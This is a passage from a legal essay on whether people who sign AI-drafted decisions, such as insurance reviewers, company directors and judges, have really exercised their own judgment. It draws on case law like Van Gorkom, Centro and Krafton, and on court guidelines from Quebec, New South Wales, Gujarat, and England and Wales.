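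### The reviewer who never opened the file

Suppose an elderly woman is recovering in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. A tool predicts that she will need 17 days, and on day 17 a model drafts a letter ending payment because she can now walk fifty metres with a frame. One reviewer, as in case C, opens the therapist's notes and confirms that the distance is correct. He also reads that she has fallen twice at night, considers whether her daughter could manage, and decides that she can go home. Another reviewer, as in case D, signs the same letter without opening anything.

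The second reviewer's strongest defence is the one Cigna might make for PxDx. If a plan covers a blood test only for listed conditions, and the doctor's bill names a condition that is not on the list, opening the file may add nothing. The letter can then state the true reason, the mismatch, and the doctor who approved the list can defend it. For such refusals, a careful list and a way to correct a wrong code may protect patients better than a doctor's glance at each bill. But many criteria cannot be checked this way. A Cigna policy that the plaintiffs quoted covers a particular ultrasound for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer, and a bill may not show whether a patient is at increased risk.

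The case of the woman with the broken hip is much less like the blood test. Samaha's defence of rubber-stamping is weaker here, because a tool's good record proves less than it seems to. A tool can predict very accurately how long past patients stayed, but if insurers cut many of those stays short, it has learned when payment tends to stop rather than when patients could safely leave. Comparing its predictions with what happened would not reveal this, because the predictions help to determine what happens.

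A treating doctor who follows an AI's recommendation too readily has usually at least seen the patient. She may know about the falls from a bruise on the patient's arm. She also has to answer questions from a patient who can refuse the treatment, whereas the reviewer's letter goes to someone who can only appeal. So a doctor who adopts a model's explanation of an operation can often make it her own during the conversation, by finding out which parts she can defend. The reviewer has only the file, and if he does not open it, his only reason is that the tool recommended refusal.

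He could honestly write, "A program predicted that you would need 17 days." But that would admit a breach of the Medicare rule, so an insurer has a strong incentive to send the letter about the fifty metres instead. That letter is harder to challenge, even though the patient's walking may have played no part in the decision to stop paying.

Many American insurers let the treating doctor telephone the reviewer to contest a refusal. The reviewer in case C can explain why the falls did not change his mind. The reviewer in case D will have to read the notes before he takes the call, and may then discover the falls and approve another week. The call is a real safeguard, but only for patients whose doctors find half an hour to make it.

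## Company directors and their own judgment

An insurer that refuses to pay for a patient's care has to tell her why, but a company's directors can usually buy a rival for £180 million without giving anyone detailed reasons. Company law requires them to inform themselves and make up their own minds. If they do, courts will largely leave their decision alone, even if it ruins the company. Using a language model to draft a board's reasons therefore seldom interferes with a duty to give them, but the directors may never form the judgment to which the courts are deferring.

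### What courts expect of a board

Lawyers call this deference the business judgment rule. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, judges presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company's interests. A shareholder who sues has to rebut this presumption before a judge will look closely at the decision. Judges defer partly because they have no special talent for business and partly because shareholders want boards to take risks. German law has a similar rule, but the directors must prove that they informed themselves properly. Britain has no explicit rule, though Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, note that procedural and evidentiary hurdles protect directors there too.

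In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court decided that a board had lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale for $55 a share, well above the market price. He called a board meeting at a day's notice. The directors listened to him for about twenty minutes and approved the sale within two hours. They had no valuation of the company, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. The court held that they had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves. The directors later said they had kept the right to accept a better offer, but the judges pointed out that the minutes did not mention it.

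The directors also invoked section 141(e) of Delaware's company statute, which protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The defence failed because Van Gorkom did not know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing, so the court would not treat his talk as a report the board could rely on. The same objection would apply to a finance director who presents a model's memorandum without checking it.

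Delaware's legislature reacted in 1986 by letting companies exempt their directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A Delaware director who approves a memorandum without scrutiny will therefore probably not have to pay damages herself, unless she acted in bad faith or for her own benefit.

Section 173 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice and give great weight to the views of a colleague who knows more about a subject, but they may not give up the decision. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, cites a 2013 English judgment on this duty in his public lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mr Justice Popplewell said in that judgment that directors breach their duty if they let a dominant colleague bamboozle or manipulate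 them into abandoning their responsibilities altogether. Bell thinks that AI, with its apparent self-confidence, can both bamboozle and manipulate.

Directors must read some documents for themselves. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case, the directors of an Australian shopping-centre group had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Their managers and auditors had also missed the error. The Federal Court held that directors may leave the preparation of accounts to others, but must read and understand the accounts themselves and "apply an enquiring mind". Justice Middleton rejected the volume of papers as an excuse because a board can control the information it receives.

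The Centro ruling is stricter than the later *McQueen* one, which let a minister rely on his department's accurate summary of a file. The Centro directors knew enough about the group's debts to have noticed the mistake in the balance sheet. If they had read only a model's summary, they would probably have seen a total that did not contradict what they knew.

### Langenbucher's ownership and trust

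Courts expect directors to decide for themselves, and in return trust them with business decisions and tolerate bad ones. In *Ownership and Trust* (2025), Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt who draws mainly on Delaware and German law, builds a general account of AI in the boardroom on this exchange. In her sense, directors own a decision if they make it themselves and answer for it. They may delegate tasks, but may not hand over their authority or hide behind another decision-maker, however capable, because the shareholders did not elect it.

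A board would clearly give up its authority if it committed to following a program's recommendations no matter what. Langenbucher expects few boards to go so far, though Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, came close. In 2014 it appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL had no vote, but according to Bell, the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to invest without VITAL's corroboration. Bell finds this hard to reconcile with collective decision-making, since it amounted to a veto. The directors could still reject investments that VITAL favoured, so they had given up only part of their discretion.

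Some German scholars go further and argue that a board abdicates whenever it uses a "black box", a program whose results nobody can explain. Langenbucher rejects this. Few directors could explain how a pocket calculator or a satellite navigation system works, but these tools supply only one element of a decision that the directors make. She gives the example of a pharmaceutical board deciding whether to fund research into protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program. The directors need to consider how reliable the predictions are, what it costs to test them and how much the company will lose if they are wrong, but they hardly need to know how AlphaFold arrived at them. She calls the prediction a known unknown, which is something boards regularly deal with.

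The calculator is a weak comparison for a board's use of AI, because engineers can explain how it works and it almost never errs. AlphaFold is a better one, because a laboratory can test a predicted structure regardless of how it was produced. Many predictions that boards rely on, such as how two workforces will get along after a merger, can't be tested until after the board has acted.

Her argument changes when the law leaves the board no choice. Suppose a bank's directors install a black-box program to decide who gets a loan, and bar it from using sex or ethnicity. The program may still use substitutes, such as first names, and produce discriminatory results. The directors cannot treat this risk as another known unknown and weigh the likely profit against the likely fines, because obeying the law is not a business judgment. Depending on how courts read the discrimination rules, the board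 may have to restrict the program's data further or stop using the program.

Langenbucher combines trust and ownership in a matrix to determine how closely a court should review a board's decision. Trust is high for decisions about business strategy and low for those about legal compliance and risk management. Ownership falls as the board relies more on others.

| | The board relied little on outside support | The board relied heavily on outside support |
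|---|---|---|
| **Business judgment** | Low scrutiny, as when AlphaFold merely prompts an investment | Medium scrutiny |
| **Compliance or risk management** | Medium scrutiny, as with a lending program that uses a short list of known data and can explain each decision | Enhanced scrutiny, as with a black box that makes lending decisions |

One board resolution can involve several kinds of question. Whether to automate lending is a business judgment, but whether the chosen program discriminates is a question of compliance, and a court would look at the two separately.

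The matrix is useful for sorting cases, but it uses two different measures of ownership. Langenbucher mostly measures ownership by how much of the work others did, but she also writes that a board fully owns its decision if it painstakingly double-checks the information it receives, however much help it had. Directors who buy a company over lunch on a friend's tip would own their decision more than directors who spend a weekend testing a sixty-page memorandum prepared by others under the first measure, but less under the second. The second measure is closer to what philosophers mean by making a reason one's own, and it seems the better guide to whether a court should defer.

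### Why a model is not just another expert

German law already has a test for advice that directors cannot fully judge. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of an executive board that had increased its company's capital in a way that turned out to be illegal. The directors had relied on a lawyer who sat on the company's supervisory board and whose firm had worked on the transaction. The court held that they should have checked whether his opinion was plausible, even though they were not lawyers. Langenbucher takes this to mean that directors must question an expert critically and compare the advice with their own experience.

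In an earlier essay, *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024), she explains why this is harder with a model. Because tools can be faulty and experts can be wrong, the law requires good tools and expects a critical dialogue with experts. In her view, neither approach suits AI, which errs differently from both. A program that predicts how the stock market will receive a company might rely on the chief executive's looks or the hours of sunshine. Such correlations can hold for years and then fail without warning. If the program is a black box, the directors will not find out which variables mattered, and may be unable to estimate how likely the prediction is to be wrong. They also cannot question the program, because "there is no conversation," she writes, even if language models give that impression.

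This describes a forecasting program better than it does a current language model. Directors can tell a language model that its growth forecast looks too high, and it will recalculate, give reasons for its assumptions or point out a weakness in theirs. Such an exchange can expose a bad argument, which is much of what the German court wanted from a plausibility check. It is a poor way to find out why the model made its recommendation, because the model's explanation may leave out what produced it. Directors can also allow for the bias a success fee may give a banker more easily than for the influence of a prompt they have never seen.

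In an interview with the European Corporate Governance Institute, Langenbucher said that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, and is lower for a drug investment than for a prediction of how courts in several countries would decide a complex legal dispute. She added that the quality of the data may matter more than any explanation, and that a board is unusually well placed to judge its own company's data.

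### A duty to use AI

Helleringer and Möslein worry instead that directors will use AI too little. Directors must act on an informed basis, and AI can analyse far more data than people can. Helleringer and Möslein therefore expect this duty to evolve into what they call an AI judgment rule, under which directors who ignored a suitable program would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Courts might also expect directors to use AI to correct their own biases.

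They offer little evidence that applies to boards. They cite Coca-Cola, which reported a large rise in sales from marketing based on data and AI, but targeting advertisements is a repetitive task with quick feedback, unlike buying a company. They acknowledge much of this, arguing that predictions help where there is relevant past data but not where events are unprecedented. Research they cite on hiring executives leaves 70 per cent of the variation in later performance unexplained. They also accept that a board may weigh the cost of more information against its value, and that some good decisions rest on intuition.

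A duty to be informed is also easy to satisfy on paper. The Trans Union directors had no valuation to look at, but today a model could write one during the meeting. Montagnani and Passador (2026) instead treat boards' use of AI as a problem of justification. A board that has to justify a decision needs to know why the valuation supports the price, and it can't learn that merely by having the document. Helleringer and Möslein come close to this point when they report studies in which people relied fully on AI advice, especially on questions with many numbers, and recommend training directors to handle such advice.

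### Bell's doubts about three protections

In his Melbourne lecture in May 2026, Bell examined three Australian statutory protections for directors and doubted that a director who relied heavily on AI could count on any of them. As a sitting judge who may have to decide these questions, he mostly raised them without answering them, and nothing he said binds a court.

Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". Section 190 of the Corporations Act frees them from responsibility for the delegate's acts if they believed on reasonable grounds that the delegate was reliable and competent. An AI program is not a person, so directors cannot delegate anything to it. Bell raises the harder case of an employee who is given a task and has AI do it. The directors may need grounds to believe that the employee is competent at the task, at using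 AI, or at both. A court might also conclude that they had in substance delegated the task to the AI, and section 190 would then not protect them.

Section 189 presumes that a director's reliance on information or advice was reasonable only if the material came from an employee, professional adviser, expert, fellow director or committee, and the director independently assessed it. A program's output therefore does not qualify unless one of those people or committees vouches for it. Bell asks how a director can independently assess advice without knowing, and perhaps without being able to know, what data and reasoning produced it.

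A director can judge some AI advice for herself. If a model's memorandum values a company by multiplying its profits by twelve, she can check the profits and ask whether twelve is reasonable, without knowing how the model produced the memorandum. But if the program reports only that the purchase has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding, she can assess only the program's record, which is likely to be short for takeovers.

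The remaining protection is Australia's business judgment rule, in section 180(2). It protects directors who make a judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in it, inform themselves to the extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that it serves the company. Courts have held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, but not if there is no arguable reasoning. They have also held that someone who never considered a question has made no judgment about it. Bell therefore thinks it "extremely doubtful" that the rule protects a director who simply adopts an AI program's recommendation.

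This seems right, provided "simply" is taken literally. A model's memorandum always contains arguable reasoning, so a director who reads it and is persuaded has a rational belief, just as she would if a consultant had persuaded her. A director who approves it unread, as the official does in case D, believes at most that the program is usually right. A court would have to decide whether that counts as a judgment about this purchase.

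Bell also takes seriously the argument that directors have a duty to use AI. He suggests that directors who want the rule's protection might increasingly benefit from asking whether they have checked their belief with appropriate programs, especially when a decision involves large volumes of data. But he thinks requiring boards to search everything available online would be too prescriptive. Their task is to ask whether they have enough reliable information, often under time pressure.

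### A chief executive and ChatGPT

In the spring of 2025, Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean games publisher Krafton, wanted to escape a contract. Krafton had bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million in 2021 and had promised up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. It had also agreed to leave the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control and to dismiss them only for cause. When Krafton forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would probably trigger a payment of about $192 million, Kim feared that paying it would make him look like a "pushover".

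*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the judgment of Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery, describes what happened next. A colleague warned Kim that dismissing the three men for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He formed a task force at its suggestion and later had it prepare a strategy in case the two sides could not reach a deal. The strategy included locking down access to the platform on which the studio sold its games, preparing material for a legal defence and repeating that quality and the fans' trust came first. Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month.

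On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three men. The only reason given in their letters was that they intended to release the game prematurely and would damage its reputation. After the studio's former shareholders sued, Krafton dropped this reason. It argued instead that the founders had dishonestly concealed how little they were working, and that all three men had downloaded company files.

Will found that these new justifications were pretexts. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for months, and a Delaware doctrine called "mend the hold" bars a party that ends a contract on one ground from switching during litigation to another it already knew about. The doctrine resembles the American rule that an agency must stand by the grounds on which it acted. Krafton had learned of the downloads only later, so it could rely on them if they met the contract's definition of cause and it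 would have dismissed the men for the downloads alone, but it proved neither. Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and extended the period for earning the extra payment by the length of time he had been out of office.

The ChatGPT material was relevant to the true reason because it showed what Kim was trying to achieve in June. There was other evidence too. Kim had complained to a colleague about a "bad deal", and when another wrote in late June that a takeover might be easier than negotiating, he replied, "Set a date." Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, but the court could read the strategy because he had shared it with a colleague. Some Krafton executives had already said in May that the game was not ready, so ChatGPT did not invent the reason in the letters, though it did recommend making quality the public theme.

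Bell uses the case to illustrate models' tendency to agree with their users, but the record is more mixed. ChatGPT first gave Kim the same unwelcome answer as his colleague. It became useful to him when he asked how to put pressure on the other side instead of whether he could avoid the payment. Someone who read only the later answers would not have known about the first.

*Krafton* is a contract case, so it doesn't settle what directors owe their company. The contract required a particular reason for dismissal, which most business decisions don't need. The case's wider lesson is about evidence. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that executives' own exchanges with AI may not be covered by the privilege that keeps lawyers' advice confidential, so opponents in a lawsuit could obtain the prompts. A shareholder with a nine-figure claim may well see what the chief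 executive typed, while a benefit claimant will almost never see an official's prompts.

### Board papers and minutes

A board's papers and minutes are usually the main evidence that it deliberated, and AI can now write both. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group announced that it was using an AI program in its boardroom, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. Informal use is probably more common. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Lee of the Federal Court of Australia remarked that many directors were using AI on their own to prepare, although few boards had formally approved it. He advised boards to adopt a policy on AI and not to "wink at" its unofficial use. According to Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), the court found that two former executives had breached their duties over money-laundering risks but cleared the seven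 non-executive directors.

Bell asks whether managers will give boards longer papers once directors have AI to read them. If managers use a model to expand ten pages of analysis into eighty, and directors use another to cut those to two, each step looks diligent, but the directors may be reading text that no person wrote about a proposal that no person has thought through. Bell suggests that boards could require managers to state whether they used AI for a paper, how they obtained and verified the information, and whether they consider it reliable. It would also help if managers attached the prompt, as Ascher recommends for agencies' drafts.

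Minutes should record the main points of the discussion and the broad reasons for a decision, not everything that anyone said. In Britain, minutes that the chair has signed are evidence of what happened at the meeting. When AI drafts them, how good they are as evidence depends on what the model was given. It can summarise the discussion if it has a transcript, but with only the agenda and the papers it may still write that the directors carefully considered the alternatives. Company secretaries wrote such sentences long before AI, but they had normally attended the meeting.

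A full transcript would be better evidence, and a board that argued properly might be glad of one. Bell is wary of transcripts because directors may speak less frankly if they know that a regulator or hostile shareholder could one day read them, and the company could accidentally lose the confidentiality of legal advice discussed in the meeting. One supplier offers to delete the transcript once the minutes are finished. That protects frank discussion, but nobody can then check the minutes against the transcript. Routine deletion under a policy would at least look very different from Kim's deletions.

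In *AI governance* (2026), the Australian lawyer Andrew Lumsden writes that AI has not changed directors' duties but has changed how courts will assess them. A model can now write polished minutes, so the questions directors sent to managers before a meeting and the changes managers made in response may be better evidence of deliberation.

### A takeover on a model's memorandum

Suppose a British brick-maker wants to buy a smaller rival. The finance director gives a model both companies' accounts and a folder of the rival's contracts, and asks for a paper recommending the purchase at £180 million. The rival makes a profit of £10 million a year. The model adds £5 million that the buyer would save by closing one of the rival's kilns, and multiplies the total by twelve:

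(10 + 5) × 12 = 180

So £60 million of the price is for savings that nobody has made yet. Without them, the same method gives a value of £120 million for the rival.

In one version, the board receives the paper on Friday and approves it on Monday in forty minutes. Several directors have read only an AI summary, which gives the price and the savings but not how much of the price depends on those savings. This board has far more documents than Trans Union's did, and its minutes will look better. But if the finance director never checked the paper, a Delaware court could treat the paper as it treated Van Gorkom's talk. A British court could find that the directors had not exercised independent judgment, and an Australian court could find that they had made no judgment for the business judgment rule to protect. Shareholders would still have to prove their case, and a claim for damages could fail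 if the directors would have bought the rival anyway.

In another version, the board asks the finance director what he told the model and which documents it had. One director, who used to run a quarry, asks whether the lease allows the kiln to close. The lease, which was not in the folder, requires the kiln to operate until 2035, so the savings disappear. The directors may still pay £180 million, because the rival owns the last large clay pit in the region and they do not want a competitor to get it. That could be a bad mistake, but the judgment would be their own, and a court would probably not interfere with it.

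In Langenbucher's matrix, the price is a business judgment on which the board had a lot of help, so a court would apply medium scrutiny. Whether the purchase needs clearance from the competition authority is a legal question. If the directors accepted the model's answer to that question without checking it, the court would apply enhanced scrutiny, so they should ask a lawyer.

Suppose the chief executive wants to buy the rival mainly because he would earn more at the head of a bigger company, and he ordered the paper to persuade the other directors. Every figure in it might be accurate. As in case E, the stated reason is respectable and the real one is missing, but here the paper misleads his fellow directors before they vote. If they knew his motive, they could discount his enthusiasm or ask him to leave the room. The business judgment rule would not protect him, because he has a personal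 interest in the decision.

If a director's real reason is a hunch that the rival's managers are unusually good, he may lawfully act on it, whereas an official usually may not refuse a benefit on intuition. He might still prefer to send the board the model's calculations, since a hunch looks weak in writing. But the hunch could be more useful to his colleagues, because they know how often he has been right about managers.

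## What regulators and court administrations require of the person who signs

Companies can mostly decide for themselves how their directors use AI, but authorities such as a chief justice, a ministry or a legislature can set rules for judges and officials, and many have done so since late 2024. The strictest rules ban any use of AI in writing reasons. Others allow AI drafts if someone checks them, or require only that the people affected can find out that AI was used.

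### Rules that keep models out of the reasons

On 31 August 2026 the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed joint guidelines, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to draft any part of a judgment's reasoning, assess evidence or work out the result. A judge may use it to correct, reword or translate a text she has already written, unless that text is a draft judgment, and she should not enter her notes on a pending case into it. A judge who did what the official does in case A would therefore go against the advice, even though the model only put her own ground into words. The guidelines are recommendations, and the chief judges expect to revise them, partly because Quebec's courts do not yet have an approved and secure tool.

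The chief judges do allow a model to summarise testimony or documents, and a judge may use the summary in the descriptive part of a text after checking and reworking it. They distinguish reporting what someone said, which anyone can compare with the source, from deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, which only the judge may do. This distinction will be hard to maintain, because a one-page summary of two hours of testimony has to leave things out. If the summary mentions the doctor's note but not the man's attempt to telephone the office, the model has already selected what counts as relevant.

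An optional checklist at the end includes questions on whether the judge formulated her own analysis before consulting the tool, whether she kept a record of it, and whether she can discard any suggestion without justifying herself. Nevada's unemployment referees would have to answer no to the last question, because their department investigates when a referee departs from the draft.

New South Wales is stricter about small tasks. Under the *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* (2024), signed by Bell as Chief Justice, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence or even proofread a draft. The Commission de révision agricole du Canada, a federal tribunal that reviews penalties in farming and food, does not let its members ask AI or anyone else to write their reasons. This rule is close to Blake's reading of the Quebec arbitration ruling, and it would also exclude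 a clerk's draft.

In India, the Gujarat High Court adopted a policy in April 2026 that forbids using AI to compose a judgment, even if a judge reviews the text afterwards. According to the version on the website TaxGuru, a judge may still use AI to improve the language and structure of a draft if the analysis is entirely the judge's own. The judge may also have AI produce an outline, but must then rewrite it. An outline determines which issues are covered and in what order, so this permission is hard to reconcile with the policy's ban on using AI, even indirectly, for judicial reasoning. Prasad (2026) reports in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* that breaking the policy is misconduct. The Punjab and Haryana High Court has since told its judicial officers not to use AI tools for writing judgments or for legal research, according to News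 Arena India.

The Supreme Court of Victoria leaves more room for argument about drafting reasons. Its guidelines of May 2026 forbid generative AI for "judicial decision-making" but allow it for summaries, chronologies, legal research and proofreading. They do not mention drafting reasons. The court had earlier told litigants that AI was not then in use for making decisions or preparing reasons, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. A judge who wants a model to write up a decision she has already made could now argue that the new wording permits it, though critics could reply that giving reasons is part of judicial decision-making.

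A ban has an advantage in case E. An official without a model would have to write that she did not believe the man, or search the file herself for a better ground. Some officials would search the file, but that takes effort, and many would probably just write what they thought. However, the ban also applies to case A, where nobody seriously doubts that the reason is the official's own.

Bans are also hard to enforce unless a judge leaves a line in the text that reveals the use of AI, as the judge in Esquel did. A judge who does not use AI may still sign text that a clerk produced with it, as the two American federal judges did in 2025. A survey in Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* found only three courts with rules on how law clerks may use AI. New South Wales and Gujarat at least require staff to tell the judge if they use it.

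### Rules that allow a draft if somebody checks it

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) treats generative AI as a potentially useful secondary tool. Judges are personally responsible for what goes out in their name and must always read the underlying documents, but they do not generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That objection weakens as models improve, but the instruction to read the documents does not depend on model quality. It also covers the version of case C in which the official opens only the doctor's note.

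Chubut's highest court approved its own AI rules in April 2025 (Poder Judicial del Chubut, *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025*). The rules allow AI to help with ideas and drafts, but trained professionals must review everything it generates before it enters a case, and nobody may delegate a decision to it. Judges do not have to record or disclose what they asked the AI, which helps explain why the appeal judges in Esquel could find out so little.

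If the official were a judge under each set of rules and her tool met the court's security requirements, the five cases would come out roughly as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New South Wales** | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| **Quebec** | Against advice | Against advice | Against advice | Against advice | Against advice |
| **Gujarat** | Doubtful | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
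| **England and Wales** | Allowed | Discouraged | Discouraged | Breach | Discouraged |
| **Chubut** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Breach | Allowed |

Case A is doubtful in Gujarat because a ground the judge has jotted down hardly counts as a draft. The columns for B and E are identical because these rules all concern what the model did and what the judge read, which are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the judge's reason for dismissing the appeal, which no administrator has tried to regulate.

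The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft the court released for comment in June, is much more favourable to AI than Gujarat's policy. Courts would presume in favour of responsible adoption. Judges could not base a result solely on AI-generated analysis, and a person would have to review any AI proposal on the merits of a case. For AI output in general, though, the responsible officer could skip verification by recording reasons in writing, and the draft would not prohibit using AI to write those reasons.

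The same draft would bar unexplainable systems from any process that may materially affect someone's rights. It defines a system as explainable if it can generate, on request, an account of its reasoning that a person without technical training can understand. Any current language model would pass, because it can write such an account. The definition does not require the account to be faithful to the system's actual reasoning, and experiments have shown that these accounts often omit the factors that changed the answer.

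### Finding out that a model was involved

Disclosure duties are meant to help a claimant find out whether anybody followed the rules in his case. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board adopted in 2019, covers systems that departments use to make administrative decisions or to assist the officials who make them. A department must assess a system's likely impact, publish the result, and tell people that it uses the system. Where the impact is high, a person must make the final decision. The department must also explain how and why it reached its decision, including the system's role and the main factors, which brings this requirement closer to a duty to give reasons than most disclosure rules. But a department could argue that cases B and E fall outside the Directive, because the model helped only with the letter.

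Tom Elsbury, who runs a business that deals with tax relief for research and development, suspected that officers at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, were using language models in their correspondence. His evidence included American spellings and dashes, according to the law firm Linklaters. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request asking how the team that checks these claims used such models. HMRC replied that it held the information but that releasing it could harm tax collection. After Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner, HMRC instead refused to confirm or deny that it held any.

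The Commissioner accepted this, but a tribunal overturned that decision in 2025. The tribunal thought HMRC's silence discouraged companies from making legitimate claims and strengthened the belief that its officers were using AI, perhaps without authorisation. Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC* reports that the tribunal found the change of position "beyond uncomfortable".

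The order gave HMRC 35 days to confirm whether it held the information. HMRC then had to supply it or refuse with reasons. The ruling does not bind other tribunals. Even from a full answer, Elsbury would have learned only what HMRC's policy was, not whether a model wrote a particular refusal or whether an officer read it. Jake Landman, a tax specialist at Pinsent Masons, says tax statutes often refer to the actions of HMRC's officers, so a decision that rests materially on AI could conflict with the statute itself.

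A claimant would learn more from disclosure in the individual case, depending on its wording. Under the Council of Europe's guidelines, courts should be transparent about which parts of a decision AI assisted. In the official's letter, "AI helped to draft the reasons" would be true in all five cases. "The official decided this appeal before AI proposed the grounds" would give the man information he could use, because it would distinguish cases B and E from the rest, but no rule described here requires the letter to include it.

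### European rights to an explanation

People in the European Union also have rights regardless of what a court or office chooses to disclose. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions, including for decisions that a statute authorises, come with safeguards such as the chance to contest the outcome. Article 15 lets them ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

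Both rights would be easy to avoid if a human signature were always enough to exempt a decision from them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman in Germany who had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and got only general information. SCHUFA pleaded trade secrecy and argued that the lender had taken the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

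By that standard, Article 22 would probably apply to the appeal in case D despite the signature. Case C depends on how much weight the official gives the proposal. If she has read the file and sometimes rejects drafts, the decision is hers. If she checks the date and has never rejected a draft whose date was right, a court might think she draws strongly on the model. In cases B and E, a person decided first, so neither right applies.

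*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a copy of the formula nor a technical account of every step would be enough. Showing her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

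An office that used a language model would find it difficult to state the principles the model actually applied, and asking the model would be a poor way to find out. The court's suggestion about different data is more practical, since the office could run the man's file again with a note for the right week. If the model still recommended dismissal, the date had not decided the matter.

The man would then know how the model used his data, but he might still not know the official's reasons. Under Cobbe's distinction between how and why, an authority can satisfy a right to learn how a system contributed to a decision without giving the decision-maker's reasons, or the other way round. In case A, the letter gives him the official's true reason without mentioning that a model worded it. In case D, the office could give him a complete technical account of the recommendation, but he would still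 not have the reasons of anybody who had considered his appeal. In case E, a full account of the model's part would reveal that the official asked for grounds after she had decided. That would rightly make him suspicious, but it would not tell him that she thought he was lying.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to joining the two. If an authority bases a decision that seriously affects someone on the output of a high-risk system, Article 86 entitles that person to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for public benefits and helping judges to research and apply the law. A tool that only improves work a person has already finished can fall outside the high-risk category, so case A would probably give no right to an explanation. Case B is arguable, since the official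 had already decided when she asked.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A related article requires the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. The official in case D could have been trained and able to override the system, and still have signed without reading.

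The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which they did not postpone, so the right it grants has formally existed since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A claimant who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

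*Reasoned A(I)dministration* concluded that neither data protection law nor the draft AI Act filled the gaps in the EU's duty to give reasons. Legislators later added Article 86 to the Act, which partly fills those gaps by requiring an authority to explain the AI's role in a decision as well as the result. The explanation does not have to give the considerations that led the official to the decision.

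### What "reviewed and verified" asserts

Most of the permissive rules rely on one assurance, that a person reviewed and verified the text. Medical regulators expect it of doctors who use scribes, and the letter that credited Kémy Adé with wiring control circuits contained it. Taken literally, it means that somebody read the text and compared its statements with the file. It doesn't cover which documents they opened, whether they had a view before they saw the draft, or whether the stated ground had anything to do with the decision. The official in case E could honestly give the assurance, since she read the letter and the date is right.

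Usually nobody else checks the signer's review. A judge in Quebec fills in a checklist for her own use, and a judge in England need not describe her preparation. Company auditors also vouch for documents that other people prepared, but international standards require them to record their work so that an experienced auditor outside the job could follow what they did. The High Court of Kerala, in India, has taken a step in that direction with a 2025 policy for district judges that requires logs of every use of AI, including the tools and the steps taken to verify the output, Storyboard18 reports.

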